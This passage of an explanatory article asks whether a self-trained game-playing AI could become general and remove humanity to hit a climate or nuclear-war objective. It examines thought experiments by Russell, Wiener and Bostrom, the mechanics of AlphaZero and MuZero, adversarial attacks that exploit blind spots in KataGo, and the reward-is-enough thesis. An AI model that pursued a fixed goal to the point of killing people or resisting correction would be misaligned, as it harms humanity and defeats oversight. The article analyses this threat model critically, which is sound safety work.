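# Could a narrow self-trained AI become general and remove humans to cut nuclear or climate risk?

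## What exactly is forecast, and where does the idea come from?

The idea that an artificial intelligence (AI) might remove humanity to protect the climate or prevent a nuclear war is one version of an older argument about machines and their goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, briefly described the climate version in 2019, the year his book *Human Compatible* was published. In a *New York Times* article that The Lowdown Blog reproduces, he asked readers to imagine a superintelligent climate-control system with the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels. He suggested that it might conclude that the solution was to reduce the human population to zero. He gave the same example on BBC Radio 4 and, according to Wells in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, added that if the designers forbade any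 plan that kills people, the system might persuade people to have fewer children and reach the same end more slowly.

Nothing in the example requires malice, or even a malfunction. Preindustrial air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, so one could write the system's score as −|C − 280|, where C is the actual concentration: the further C strays from 280, the lower the score. People do not appear in that formula. A world of eight billion people at 280 parts per million and an empty world at 280 score exactly the same, and if the empty world is the easier one to reach, the system heads for it. A ban on killing strikes one plan off the list but leaves the score as it was, so the search moves on to the next plan that works. Russell was explicit that he did not mean the film plot in which a robot becomes conscious and starts to hate people. His complaint is with what he calls the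 standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. (His own remedy is a machine that stays uncertain about what people want.)

### Wiener's war game and Bostrom's smiles

The worry is nearly as old as the computer. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing told his audience to expect machines to take control at some stage. Russell believes Turing had badly chosen objectives in mind, though Turing doesn't mention them in the quoted words. Wiener (1960) describes such a mechanism in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*.

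Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He disputed the view that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. His counterexample was the checkers-playing program, which IBM had developed. The simplest such program gives fixed numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces won or lost and their mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time, reviews earlier games, works out which weights went best with winning, and adopts them. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

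He then applied the technique to nuclear war. He thought learning machines might well come to control the button in a "push-button war". They would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

Wiener also gave more ordinary examples. A bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with stock he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener worried about literal-mindedness combined with speed, because a machine that acts faster than people can follow may finish before they know that anything needs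 correcting. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The bottle factory ruins one man, but causing extinction would take a far more capable machine, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considers a programmer who wants to give a worthwhile final goal to a "seed AI", an early system that goes on to improve itself. His example is happiness, but he remarks that similar issues would arise with justice, freedom or "ecological balance", so the book already contained the climate version in outline. In his framework, the system assigns a number, called the utility, to every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The programmer therefore has to find a formula that gives its highest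 numbers to the outcomes people would actually want, including outcomes that nobody has thought of.

Bostrom calls one way of failing at this "perverse instantiation": the system meets the wording of its goal in a way that the goal's author would reject. If the goal is to make people smile, the author pictures jokes, but the system may find it more reliable to paralyse everyone's facial muscles. A commentary on the book from IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, attributes the gap to biases and filters in human thinking, which keep programmers from anticipating such options and which a machine may lack. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, notes two features of what Bostrom calls malignant failures, the ones that end in human extinction. People get no second try, and only an extraordinarily competent system could cause such a failure, whereas many failed AI projects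 would simply not do much. The guide also answers the objection that such a clever machine would know what its makers meant. According to the guide, the machine would know, but it would still pursue smiles because that is the goal it was given.

Some years before the climate example, Russell was making the same point with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) reports the comparison and adds its own example. The owner of a household robot asks for a high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat, so the robot cooks the family cat.

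### The nuclear version

The same reasoning applies if the objective is to prevent nuclear war, because a planet without people has no nuclear wars. Wiener's war game is the closest earlier argument, though his machine sacrifices the nation to win a war, not to prevent one. Most of the familiar imagery comes from films. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and imposes peace by threatening to fire the missiles. It rules people but does not exterminate them. The military computer in *WarGames* (1983) almost starts a real war while playing a simulated one. It gives up after playing noughts and crosses against itself and running through every nuclear exchange it can simulate without finding a winner. Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* (1984), decides that all people are a threat and uses a nuclear war to destroy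 them. This is nearly the reverse of the forecast, in which an AI removes people to prevent nuclear war.

These films are stories, so their writers can choose whatever abilities and motives suit the plot without having to defend them. Wiener's war game, Bostrom's smiles and Russell's climate system are arguments in the form of thought experiments. A critic can dispute their premises, but they are not observations. Russell, for example, stipulated that his climate-control system was superintelligent and reasoned from there, rather than building one and watching what it did.

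### The terms

A narrow AI system is competent only in the domain it was trained on, such as one board game. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, is the standard self-trained example. The NZ Herald describes a more everyday example, a program that competed with lawyers at spotting offending passages in text. The program, which was useless at any other task, found 94% of the passages in 26 seconds, while the lawyers found 85% and took 92 minutes on average.

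A general system can learn and act competently across most tasks that people do, including unfamiliar ones. Russell's stricter definition of general-purpose AI requires a system to quickly learn to perform at a high level in any setting where people can perform well. He also warns against placing machines on a single scale of intelligence. A search engine stores and recalls information very well but cannot plan, and the opposite is true of a chess program. A system may therefore become general unevenly, without overtaking people at any single moment.

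The distinction matters to the forecast because narrowness is a large part of why fixed goals have done limited harm so far. In a podcast interview, Russell and Woodson (2020) discussed why chess programs never try to bribe the referee or hypnotise the opponent, though either would help them win. Russell said the programs are too limited to think of such actions, and that a more intelligent one would start to consider actions away from the board.

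An objective is the quantity that people build, train or tell a system to maximize or minimize. Some machines have no objective. Conn points out that the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, doesn't aim for a clean floor. It follows a procedure that its designers expect to clean the floor, and if a kitten has made a mess on the carpet, it spreads the mess around the room.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a higher score, called the reward, becomes more likely. In the textbook form, the system receives a reward r at each moment and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … as large as possible. The discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re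 Wrong* that such algorithms "accept any reward signal", whether it counts paper clips or digits of pi. A system trained with one reward can later receive a quite different objective from a user, as an instruction in plain English.

Self-training means training on experience or problems that the system generates itself, without human examples. Wiener's checkers programs came close to this, since they improved by studying the record of past games. Pretraining is almost the opposite: a language model's first training stage, in which it learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text. Its later abilities therefore start from what people have written. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, other software executes it, the result goes back into the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. This lets the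 model take actions as well as answer questions.

### Five steps

With these terms the forecast comes apart into five claims.

1. A system trains itself, on games or problems that it generates.
2. Its ability becomes general, so that skill in the training domain grows into competence at most of what people do.
3. It pursues a fixed goal about climate or war, such as 280 parts per million or no nuclear detonations, and does not treat that goal as open to correction.
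4. Removing humans scores best on the goal, ahead of every other plan within the system's reach, including clean power stations and disarmament treaties.
5. It has the means to remove them, and nobody stops it.

None of the older arguments includes the whole chain in this form. Wiener's checkers programs improve themselves but stay narrow. Russell's climate example leaves out how the system learned and starts with a superintelligence that already has its goal. Bostrom's seed AI covers self-improvement and general ability, but self-improvement is broader than learning without human examples. Someone can therefore accept Russell's example without accepting the forecast, which adds a claim about where the superintelligence comes from.

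For the forecast to come true all five claims must hold together, and the probability of that is a product:

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

Long chains shrink quickly. If every factor were 50%, the product would be about 3%; if every factor were 90%, it would be about 59%. (These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Expert estimates mostly concern AI catastrophe in general, which is a broader event.)

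The word "given" means that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened. The number for the last step is therefore the chance that a general system with a settled reason to remove people could overpower humanity, not the chance that any AI system could. Such a system is much more likely to find the means than a chess program is. Anyone who forgets this will multiply five small numbers and get a reassuring answer that is only an artifact of the method. Earlier steps can also make a later one less likely. A system with broad competence may better understand what its operators meant, which could make a crude fixed goal less likely once its ability is general.

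Even if the product is low, AI risk as a whole could still be high, because several routes to disaster do not involve all five steps. For this reason, Russell wanted to keep autonomous weapons separate from his main concern. They are dangerous even if they are not intelligent enough to take over anything, because no human has to trigger each attack and their owner can therefore scale up killing as easily as a computation. In the same interview he discussed misuse, where people supply the harmful purpose, and enfeeblement, where machines run so much of civilisation that people lose the incentive to learn how it works. A general system that gained its abilities from pretraining on human text and pursued a goal unrelated to carbon dioxide or warheads would not fit the first and third steps as written, but it could still do everything the fifth describes.

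## How does a self-trained game player learn, and how far does its skill reach?

The forecast's first claim, that a system trains itself, is the best established of the five. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. AlphaGo's networks first learned from the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against themselves. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), learned only by playing against itself.

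In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and called the program AlphaZero. Both programs combine a neural network, which evaluates a position in one step, with a search that looks ahead. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training pushes the network to imitate the search. The improved network then makes the search better, and this cycle can repeat over millions of games without a human teacher.

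### The network and the search

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which training changes little by little. AlphaZero's network computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here, s is the position on the board, θ is the full set of parameters and f is the calculation. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each move a. The output v is a single number between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In a game without draws, v = 0.5 means a 75% chance of winning. The parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless.

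The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move a in each position s of the tree it stores three numbers:

- P(s,a), the probability that the network gave the move
- N(s,a), the number of times the search has already tried it
- Q(s,a), the average of the estimates that came back from those tries

One pass down the tree is a simulation. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the highest value of

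Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Σ N(s,b) is the total number of visits to all the moves b available in that position. The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to moves that look promising but have had few tries. Its value can matter a good deal. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim and found that several values common in other games worked badly there.

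Suppose that c = 1 and there are two moves. Move A has Q = 0.5, P = 0.2 and nine visits. Move B has Q = 0.4, P = 0.6 and no visits. The position has nine visits in all, and the square root of nine is three:

A: 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 / 10 = 0.56

B: 0.4 + 0.6 × 3 / 1 = 2.2

The search tries B, even though A has the better average, because the network gives B a high probability and the search has not yet checked it. The 0.4 is an assumption, since an untried move has no estimates to average. MuZero, a later program from DeepMind, starts untried moves at Q = 0 (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). With that rule, B would still score higher, 1.8 to 0.56.

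Now suppose the visit to B returns an estimate of −0.5. B's total falls to −0.5 + 0.6 × √10 / 2, or about 0.45, while A's stays at about 0.56, so the search goes back to A. If A's average remains 0.5, the search tries B again after three more visits to A, because the growing number of visits slowly raises the total of any move the search has neglected.

A simulation ends when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the resulting v in the average for each move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move, which takes about 40 milliseconds in chess. The share of simulations that began with each move then becomes that move's probability in a new list, π. A move that began 600 of the 800 simulations has a probability of 0.75.

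### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero plays both sides of every training game. It draws its moves at random according to π, and the program adds some noise to the network's probabilities so that the search also tries unlikely moves. When the game ends, the rules supply the result z. Every position in the game now comes with the search's preferences and the eventual outcome, and these serve as targets in the training loss:

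l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

A loss measures error, and training changes θ in small steps that reduce it. The term (z − v)² compares the estimate v with the real result z. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, it equals (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The expression πᵀ log p is the sum, over all moves, of each move's π times the logarithm of its p. With the minus sign in front, the term is smallest when p matches π. For two moves with π = (0.9, 0.1), a network that outputs (0.5, 0.5) has an error of 0.69 on this term, and one that outputs (0.9, 0.1) has an error of 0.33. ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters, and penalising it discourages very large values. The c in front of it is a different constant from the c in the search.

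Human games appear nowhere in this loss. The only outside information is z, a single number at the end of each game.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The chess version played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, a champion chess program, and it later lost none of the games in a 100-game match against it. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been directing the search towards the most important moves. During training it also independently discovered the twelve openings that people play most often. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero had already beaten an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

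AlphaZero was less tailored to a particular game than AlphaGo Zero. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero turned each training position into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero did not use it. AlphaGo Zero also generated games with its best network until a new one beat it by a margin of 55%, whereas AlphaZero continually updated a single network.

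### What people still supplied

A program that learns without human games still depends on a lot of human work. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. They designed the network's inputs and outputs to fit the board and how the pieces move. They set the amount of noise according to the typical number of legal moves, and declared very long chess and shogi games drawn. People also chose the win signal, the network's design and the search formula.

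AlphaZero used the rules inside its search tree to produce the next position, exclude illegal moves and stop at the end of a game. In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all three uses with a model that the program learns. The model's first function turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible move and computes the next internal state and any immediate reward. The third computes p and v from an internal state, much as AlphaZero's network did from a board. The search runs through these internal states without using the rules.

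MuZero's training only requires its predictions of reward, outcome and search preferences to be accurate over five hypothetical steps, so its internal state does not have to look like a board. Trained this way, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go and set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari video games. It still relied on the real game to determine which moves were legal in the current position, carry out the chosen move and provide the score.

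Nobody has an exact rulebook for the climate or for an international crisis. MuZero shows that a program can plan without one, but it learned its model through an enormous amount of practice, including 20 billion frames of Atari play. Nobody can rerun the climate or a nuclear standoff that many times. Wiener met the same difficulty when he assumed that a machine would have to learn war from war games. A climate or defence version of MuZero would probably have to practise in a simulation that people had written, and it would learn any mistakes in that simulation.

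Errors in a learned model also limit how much planning helps. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched up to a hundred times longer than it had in training. In Atari, where its model was probably less accurate, the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move.

### One algorithm, separate players

The word "general" in the title of the AlphaZero paper describes the algorithm. Silver and colleagues used the same procedure, network architecture and almost all the same settings for three games, but trained a separate network for each. The chess network was trained only on chess and could not accept a Go position as input, because it takes 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares, while the Go network takes 17 grids of 19 × 19 points. The chess network's output covers 4,672 possible moves, compared with 362 for the Go network.

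The 119 grids record where the pieces stood in the last eight positions, whether positions have recurred, which colour is to play, how many moves the players have made, who may still castle and how long the game has gone without progress. Nothing in them represents people, carbon dioxide or missiles, and every output is a chess move.

Training strengthens an internal feature if it helps to predict the game's result or the move probabilities the search produces, and knowledge of emissions helps with neither in chess. Even a model of human players would not help, because the opponent is another copy of the program. This also explains Russell's remark that chess programs never try to bribe the referee, since the program's input has no information about a referee and its 4,672 possible outputs are all chess moves.

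The forecast's second claim requires one trained system's skill to spread beyond its training domain. People can reuse AlphaZero's training method wherever they can supply rules and a score, but each use requires a new training run, so AlphaZero is not an example of such spread.

### Blind spots in Nim and Go

A self-trained player can also have gaps in its skill at its own game. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position that can legally arise. A champion could perhaps succeed by steering every game into positions it knows. Self-play rewards winning, so it can produce a champion that is not an expert.

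They tested this with Nim, a children's game with a complete mathematical solution. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Their study first appeared in 2022, and Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) announced its publication in the journal *Machine Learning* in March 2026.

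To find the winning move, one writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. Heaps of 1, 3 and 5 look like this:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The player about to move will lose to an opponent who makes no mistakes if every column contains an even number of ones. Here all three counts are odd, so the player to move can win. The winning move is to reduce the heap of 5 to 2, which is 010 in binary, leaving zero, two and two ones in the columns. Any reply changes a single heap and so makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make the counts even again. If the opponent takes the heap of 1, for example, heaps of 3 and 2 remain, and the first player reduces the 3 to 2. After that, the first player matches each of the opponent's moves by taking the same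 number from the other heap, and so takes the last counter.

The rule depends on parity, that is, on whether a count is odd or even, so seeing only some of the heaps doesn't help predict who is winning. Suppose the third heap is hidden and equally likely to hold any number of counters from zero to seven. If the visible heaps hold 1 and 3, the position is lost only if the hidden heap holds 2. If they hold 1 and 4, it is lost only if the hidden heap holds 5. The chance of a lost position is one in eight in both cases. In chess or Go, part of the board usually gives a fair indication of who is winning. An extra queen, for example, is a good sign even if the rest of the position is unknown. Neural networks learn well from such clues because each one reduces the error a little, but Nim offers very few.

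Self-play makes the problem worse because early games between nearly random players often end with the wrong winner, so many of the training labels are false. If the network can't extract the rule from these labels, it gives the search no useful guidance. The search then returns poor targets, and the cycle stalls, although it worked well in chess.

Zhou and Riis put the method's limit at fewer than 10 heaps, although they might have expected it to handle more than 50. They trained programs on boards of five, six and seven heaps. The first five heaps held 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the sixth held 11 and the seventh held 13. The network learned to tell won positions from lost ones with 90% accuracy on five heaps and a little over 60% on six, but its accuracy stayed near 50% on seven, about what guessing would achieve. The seven-heap game has only 645,120 possible positions, far fewer than chess.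 Three opening moves win, but the search failed to identify any of them after more than 4 million simulations.

The five-heap program also misjudged some positions. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap. The network assigned 97.4% of its probability to taking eight, which loses. Extra searching did so little good because the search formula gives a move with a tiny P only a tiny bonus for being untried, so the search rarely examines it. The percentages Zhou and Riis report imply that the winning move received one visit in 65,536 simulations and about nine in 4.2 million.

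Two control experiments point to the network's difficulty with parity and make it unlikely that self-play itself was the main problem. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables that store a separate entry for every position. On five heaps, the tables chose moves about twice as accurately as the network had, but estimated who was winning only about as well. In the other, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. Parity then no longer matters, and the best strategy is to take one counter at a time. The same kind of network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training.

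The experiment used small networks whose design made the order of the heaps matter, although order makes no difference in Nim. Zhou and Riis accept that other designs might do better, and they do not claim to have proved that the method can never master the game. A short conventional program that counts the columns plays perfectly on any board, so the weakness lies in this way of learning, not in computers in general. In its announcement, Queen Mary also stresses that the findings do not diminish self-play's successes in chess and Go.

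But the problem occurs in chess as well as Nim. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves in a game against Stockfish. When Zhou and Riis gave it the position again, it examined more than a million positions without finding the mate. A conventional chess search would typically find it almost immediately.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues (2023) deliberately looked for such gaps in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it query the copy's network without limit. Trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo ran 10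 million simulations per move.

The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved networks (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). Before the extra training, the original attack had won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. One new attacker won 65% against the December 2023 network at that setting, and another won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations, so the defence helped but did not remove the weakness.

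Tseng and colleagues also tried their own defences. They trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, then beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either. The researchers suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that plays only its equal may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

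These figures describe KataGo as it was up to May 2024, but they remain good evidence that a program can be far above human level on average and still lose in a way that a person could teach a beginner to avoid. They are less reassuring about safety, because the attackers practised for as long as they liked against a frozen copy of KataGo, and people facing a dangerous system might not be able to do that.

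### Self-play in a game of hidden information

Self-play has nevertheless succeeded in new games. Schrittwieser and colleagues' MuZero did not directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker. Generals.io is an online strategy game of this kind. Two players move armies around a grid at the same time, each seeing only the squares near their own territory, and the first to capture the enemy's general wins. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presented a program that learned the game from random play, without human demonstrations and with a reward based only on winning or losing.

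After each batch of games, Straka and colleagues' method raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the network had predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. It doesn't use tree search. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The program finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public server and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. By 20 September 2026 it had beaten the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Straka and colleagues also cite a similar self-trained program that reached superhuman strength at Stratego, a board game in which the players hide the identity of their pieces.

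The network also developed something like an estimate of where the hidden general was. Straka and colleagues examined one of its attention heads, which are components that weight some parts of the input more heavily than others. After first contact with the enemy but before the general came into view, this head put most weight on the right patch of the map 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. They don't claim that the program relies on this head to make decisions. Still, the result suggests that self-play can produce internal representations of things the input does not show, at least when that information is useful for winning the game.

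People again contributed much to the training. Straka and colleagues wrote a simulator that runs more than 40 million turns a second, designed input features that include a memory of earlier sightings, and devised a sequence of lessons. The lessons began with the generals two to six squares apart and increased the distance in stages, because a random player almost never captures a distant general, and wins from normal starting positions would have been too rare to learn from. The game can also involve teams or several separate players, but the program has learned only the two-player version.

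### What more computing would change

More computing power would make a player of this type stronger at its own game. It could train on more positions, use a larger network and search further ahead. AlphaZero, for example, plays better when it has more time per move. In some cases, reaching superhuman level seems to take only modest computing power. The Generals.io program needed four processors for a week, while AlphaZero used thousands of chips, although the games are too different for a direct comparison. We can reasonably expect self-trained programs to master many more games for which someone can write a fast simulator.

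Extra search helps less when a network has a blind spot. Four million simulations did not overcome the Nim program's blind spot. Searching more made KataGo lose to its attackers less often but did not stop the losses. Larger networks, better designs or more varied opponents might fix such faults, but only some of these are a matter of computing power.

More computing power alone would not change the system's inputs, outputs or score. With a thousand times the hardware, AlphaZero's chess network would choose better from the same 4,672 moves. Before such a system could do anything about carbon dioxide or warheads, people would have to build a simulation of the economy or of a military crisis, decide what counts as winning and connect the outputs to real equipment. Scoring would be especially difficult because a real attempt to prevent nuclear war produces very few results, whereas a chess program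 receives millions in a few hours. The only clear failure would be a nuclear war, which would come too late to learn from.

A system built this way could be dangerous while remaining narrow. Wiener's machine for push-button war did not need to understand anything beyond its war game, because its makers had already put it in charge of the weapons. The forecast instead describes a system that starts with a limited task and acquires the remaining abilities by training itself. More self-training has made the game players better within the domain people defined, but that domain has grown only when people enlarged it. This limit is much weaker for a language model that practises on problems it creates, because pretraining on human text has already given it inputs and outputs that cover most of the subjects people write about.

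## Can self-training produce general ability?

AlphaZero was skilled only at the games that people had defined for it. But David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, thinks that trial and error can produce general intelligence if the learner's environment is rich enough. If he is right, the forecast's second claim, that a self-trained system's ability becomes general, is plausible.

### The reward thesis

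Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward. On this view, a learner in a complicated world would acquire perception, language and social skill because they help it earn reward, so these abilities would need no separate explanations.

One of their examples is an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect a few, it must recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect a great many, it might need to understand how tides move them, use vehicles, persuade people to help or build a company. The reward depends only on pebbles, but in our world knowing about tides and companies helps the agent collect more of them. AlphaZero fits this account, because only knowledge of chess increases its reward when it plays chess. By the same reasoning,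 even a score as crude as −|C − 280| could lead a learner to become general if it learned in a world with power stations, governments and people.

Some critics doubt that a single number can carry enough information. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew et al., 2022) argued that intelligent behaviour has to balance several objectives, and that merging them into one reward fixes the balance in advance. Suppose one plan scores 1 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 for safety and 1 for speed, and a compromise scores 0.4 on both. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the compromise always gets 0.4 and the better of the other two plans gets at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. But a reward need not be a weighted average. If it equals the lower of the two scores, the compromise gets 0.4 and the other plans get 0. A single reward could still commit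 the learner to a bad balance, but that affects safety more than whether the learner would become intelligent.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which Precup and Singh co-wrote, proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. For example, suppose an agent alternates between two rooms and should turn the same way in both, either left or right. Left-left and right-right should then earn the same total, M, and the mixed policies, left-right and right-left, should earn less. But the two mixed policies together receive the same four rewards as the two consistent ones, so their totals also add up to 2M, and at least one of them must earn M or more. The reward therefore cannot single out the consistent policies. Including the agent's previous turn in its situation is a modest change that fixes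 this.

A bigger, practical gap in the thesis is that *Reward is Enough* offers no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need. An agent that starts with random movements may pick up a pebble by accident, but it won't found a pebble company that way, so training can't reinforce that behaviour. The Generals.io program needed artificially easy lessons for the same reason. Evolution did produce general intelligence by something like trial and error, but it took billions of years and countless organisms. The thesis explains why a very successful reward-maximiser would have to be general, but not whether a machine that starts from nothing would become one in any reasonable time.

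### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton turned the thesis into a research programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think language models have learned much from human data but will need another source to go far beyond what people know. The future agents they describe would learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world rather than people's opinions of an answer. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes world models, internal simulations like the one MuZero learned, as central to this vision.

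One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a scientific agent that tries to reduce global warming and is rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide levels. This objective is close to the one in Russell's thought experiment, but Silver and Sutton present it as a promising direction for research. They do not want the reward formula to be permanent, and they suggest that signs of human concern could change it. A system making paperclips, for instance, would then be corrected before it used up the Earth's resources. The forecast's third claim assumes that no such correction takes place.

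Silver left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, partners at Sequoia, which co-led the investment, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining. Such a system would match the first two steps of the forecast far better than a language model does.

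Ineffable Intelligence has not yet made any results public. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, an undated forecast written after the company's computing cluster started up in June 2026, found no paper, demonstration or benchmark score. Kahn's article of 7 September reports the new staff but no technical result. FutureSearch's median date for a first result is February 2028, with an 80% interval from February 2027 to June 2030, and it considers a game or simulated environment the most likely subject. The size of the investment shows that experienced people take the approach seriously, but it isn't evidence that the approach works. Researchers are also divided. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still believe that language models can go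 a long way.

### Training in many simulated worlds

Researchers have already moved reinforcement learning from single games to large collections of tasks. Some results, like AlphaZero's, show only that the training method is general.

DreamerV3 learns a world model from experience and then practises inside that model. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) applied it with the same settings to more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations or a planned sequence of lessons, although the researchers rewarded it for each of twelve milestones along the way. However, they trained a new network for each task, so the network that collects diamonds cannot play Atari games.

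*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent), a single network that handled many tasks. It trained in a simulated three-dimensional world where the layout, objects, goal and rules for combining objects all varied, and the training favoured tasks near the limit of its ability. DeepMind then gave it unfamiliar tasks, with several attempts at each. Its parameters no longer changed, but it could remember what it had tried, so it experimented in the early attempts and then used what it had found. On many tasks it adapted about as quickly as people did.

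This is evidence for the forecast's second claim, because AdA learned without human demonstrations and could work out rules it had not seen before. But its generality was limited to one family of tasks. People had built every task from the same set of ingredients, and the simulator could always check whether the agent had reached the goal. Training in that environment would not have taught AdA to read a treaty or write a computer program.

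DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) has a much wider range. It plays many commercial video games from the image on the screen, follows instructions in ordinary language, and can act in games outside its training. After learning from human demonstrations, it can also improve through its own play in a new game, while DeepMind's language model Gemini suggests tasks and scores the attempts. But SIMA 2 is built on Gemini and gets much of its breadth from Gemini's pretraining on human data, so it is weak evidence that self-training alone can produce general ability. AdA, which trained without human data, was limited to a world of simple objects.

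### A model that sets its own problems

The nearest equivalent of AlphaZero's self-play for language models is a system that writes its own exercises. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, without human-written problems or human marking. The model acts as both a proposer, which invents small programming problems, and a solver, which tries to answer them.

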